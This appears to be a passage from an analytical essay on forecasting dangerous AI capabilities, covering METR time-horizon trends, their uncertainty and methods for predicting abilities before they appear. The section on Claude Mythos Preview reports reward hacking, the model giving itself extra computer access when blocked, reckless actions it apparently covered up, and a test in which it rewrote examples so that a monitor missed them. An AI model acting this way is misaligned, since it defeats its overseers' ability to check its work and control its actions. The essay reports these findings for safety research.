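The 89-day figure is uncertain. With METR's previous set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would lengthen the gap to 218 days. For the period since 2023, METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, which implies a gap of 214 to 322 days. The choice of period and tasks therefore changes the estimated gap by several months, and it is also uncertain whether the trend will continue.

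The estimates for individual recent models are even less reliable. METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it cannot, and the best models had begun to succeed at nearly everything in the January set. Human experts had completed only 5 of the set's 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, and METR estimated the human times for the rest.

Lee reports that METR put Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval includes both invented thresholds, so a tester could not have told whether the model was too weak to set off the alarm, had just set it off, or was already dangerous.

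METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available reduces Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, to about seven hours. Errors in the estimated task lengths probably also make the most capable models look better than they are. One correction for this lowers their time horizons by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out reductions anywhere from zero to 60%.

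These errors do not mean that progress is slower than people expect. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by someone at METR, describes forecasts of software ability that already felt much too conservative to their author a month later. The trend from 2019 to 2025 had implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's next set of measurements, which included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, the fourfold gap lasts a little over seven months.

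The new measurements also included work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon measured on software tasks may therefore be a fair guide to abilities such as writing exploits, where a program can check success, but a poor guide to abilities that require judgement in unfamiliar situations.

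OpenAI's figures for its own research suggest how large the difference might be. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to these figures gives a rough 50% time horizon of a little under one hour in March and a little over two hours in October, both far below a working week. These estimates imply that the horizon doubles about every five months, so a fourfold gap corresponds to about ten months. The calculation uses only two points for each month, and researchers may have given the agents different kinds of task as they improved.

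In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolating METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real work. He finds that OpenAI's time horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predict. This is good evidence against reading METR's figures as the length of real projects that AI can complete. But an attacker who can try many times may not need 80% reliability.

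The gap could also shrink if AI speeds up AI research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that development there, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was already very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They attributed the speedup mostly to help from AI models. If the 89-day doubling time halved, the hypothetical gap would last 89 days, and a test run every six months would miss it about half the time.

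Outsiders cannot easily check the finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 89-day figure may already include some of the speed-up, because progress has been faster since 2024. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November does not suggest that the doubling time has halved since January.

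### Signs during Mythos Preview's training

A warning can come in time but be too unclear to act on. Anthropic admits in Claude Mythos Preview's system card, and again in its risk report, that it began using the model internally before it understood how much risk the model posed. Its monitoring of training had shown loosely similar behaviours, which caused some concern, but "it was not clear how these would generalize to real use".

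In training, the model engaged in reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. It also sometimes gave itself more access to the computer it was running on when something blocked its progress. In use, early versions sometimes took reckless measures to complete difficult tasks, and in rare cases seemed to cover them up. Anthropic found the most worrying behaviour of this early period during complex work inside the company, not in its tests.

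When Anthropic tested the monitoring on a varied set of known examples of reward hacking, the monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe problem. After Mythos Preview rewrote the examples up to ten times with access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of them fell below that level. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against the monitor.

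Anthropic had no way to predict the model's behaviour in use from its behaviour in training. It now thinks the model mainly generalised wrongly from its training, in a way that would not have left direct evidence in the training data. Successful reward hacks may also have caused some of the behaviour. Anthropic arrived at these explanations afterwards, and nobody could have used either one to predict how serious the problem would become.

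This case concerns a propensity more than a capability, so it is not quite the same as a failed precursor test, but it shows a problem that more frequent testing would not solve. After the early internal use, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised such behaviour. All the severe incidents it observed involved versions that predated some of its most effective training changes. Limited use of the model therefore gave a useful warning, but only because the company was already exposed to some of the risk.

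### Forecasting from other models

Two methods published in 2024 try to predict an ability before any model has it, without requiring testers to guess its components. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto used the scores of about 100 public models on standard tests. Models that do well on one such test tend to do well on the others, so a few numbers can summarise most of the differences between them. With a single number S, a simplified version of their method is

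S = k · log C + m
P(success) = σ(bS + c)

where C is the computing power used in training. The values of k and m differ between families of models, because some developers get more ability from the same computing power. The values of b and c depend on the task but are the same for all families. Researchers can therefore combine results from many developers and avoid training a long series of models themselves.

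Applied in hindsight, this method predicted several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly. It also predicted how well models such as GPT-4 would do on agentic tasks from their scores on simpler tests. But some models had already succeeded on these tasks, and the method needs such successes to estimate b and c.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six related forecasting methods on 38 models, then predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of the problems on SWE-bench, the test of software repair, by the beginning of 2026. Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% when it came out in February, and Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April. The forecast was fairly accurate for one made a year ahead.

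Dangerous abilities may be harder to predict in this way. Apollo Research cites Ruan and colleagues as a reason to expect specific abilities to rise with general ability. Results on its precursor tests fitted that pattern well, but results on its scheming tests fitted it much less well, perhaps because they depend partly on a model's propensity to scheme. Naam also argues that extrapolations based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which likewise combines many test results into one score, overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. So a general score seems to predict other test scores better than it predicts behaviour outside tests.

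The other method uses fine-tuning to make an ability appear in smaller models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell, Eric Wallace and colleagues started with models that did no better than guessing on a task when given only a few examples in the prompt. After fine-tuning on the task, models began to succeed at a smaller size than they otherwise would, and more fine-tuning data lowered that size further. The researchers measured how this size changed with the amount of data and used the result to estimate how large a model would have to be to succeed without fine-tuning.

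They tested this on four standard sets of questions, including school mathematics, and checked the predictions against existing larger models. In some cases they could predict the appearance of an ability from models trained with as little as a quarter of the computing power used for the first model to show it. A developer that increases computing power tenfold from one model to the next would need to predict further ahead.

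Later experiments suggest that a forecast based on one kind of training, such as fine-tuning, may not hold for a model trained another way. Fine-tuning helped far more than RL alone on the four text operations, and in Kang and colleagues' work a better score after fine-tuning did not always mean a better result after RL. These experiments did not test Snell and colleagues' formula directly.

Fine-tuning also requires examples of the ability, as Barnett and Thiergart point out. Testers could try the method on exploit writing, using thousands of known software vulnerabilities, but they have no such collection for scheming or for kinds of attack that nobody has yet invented.
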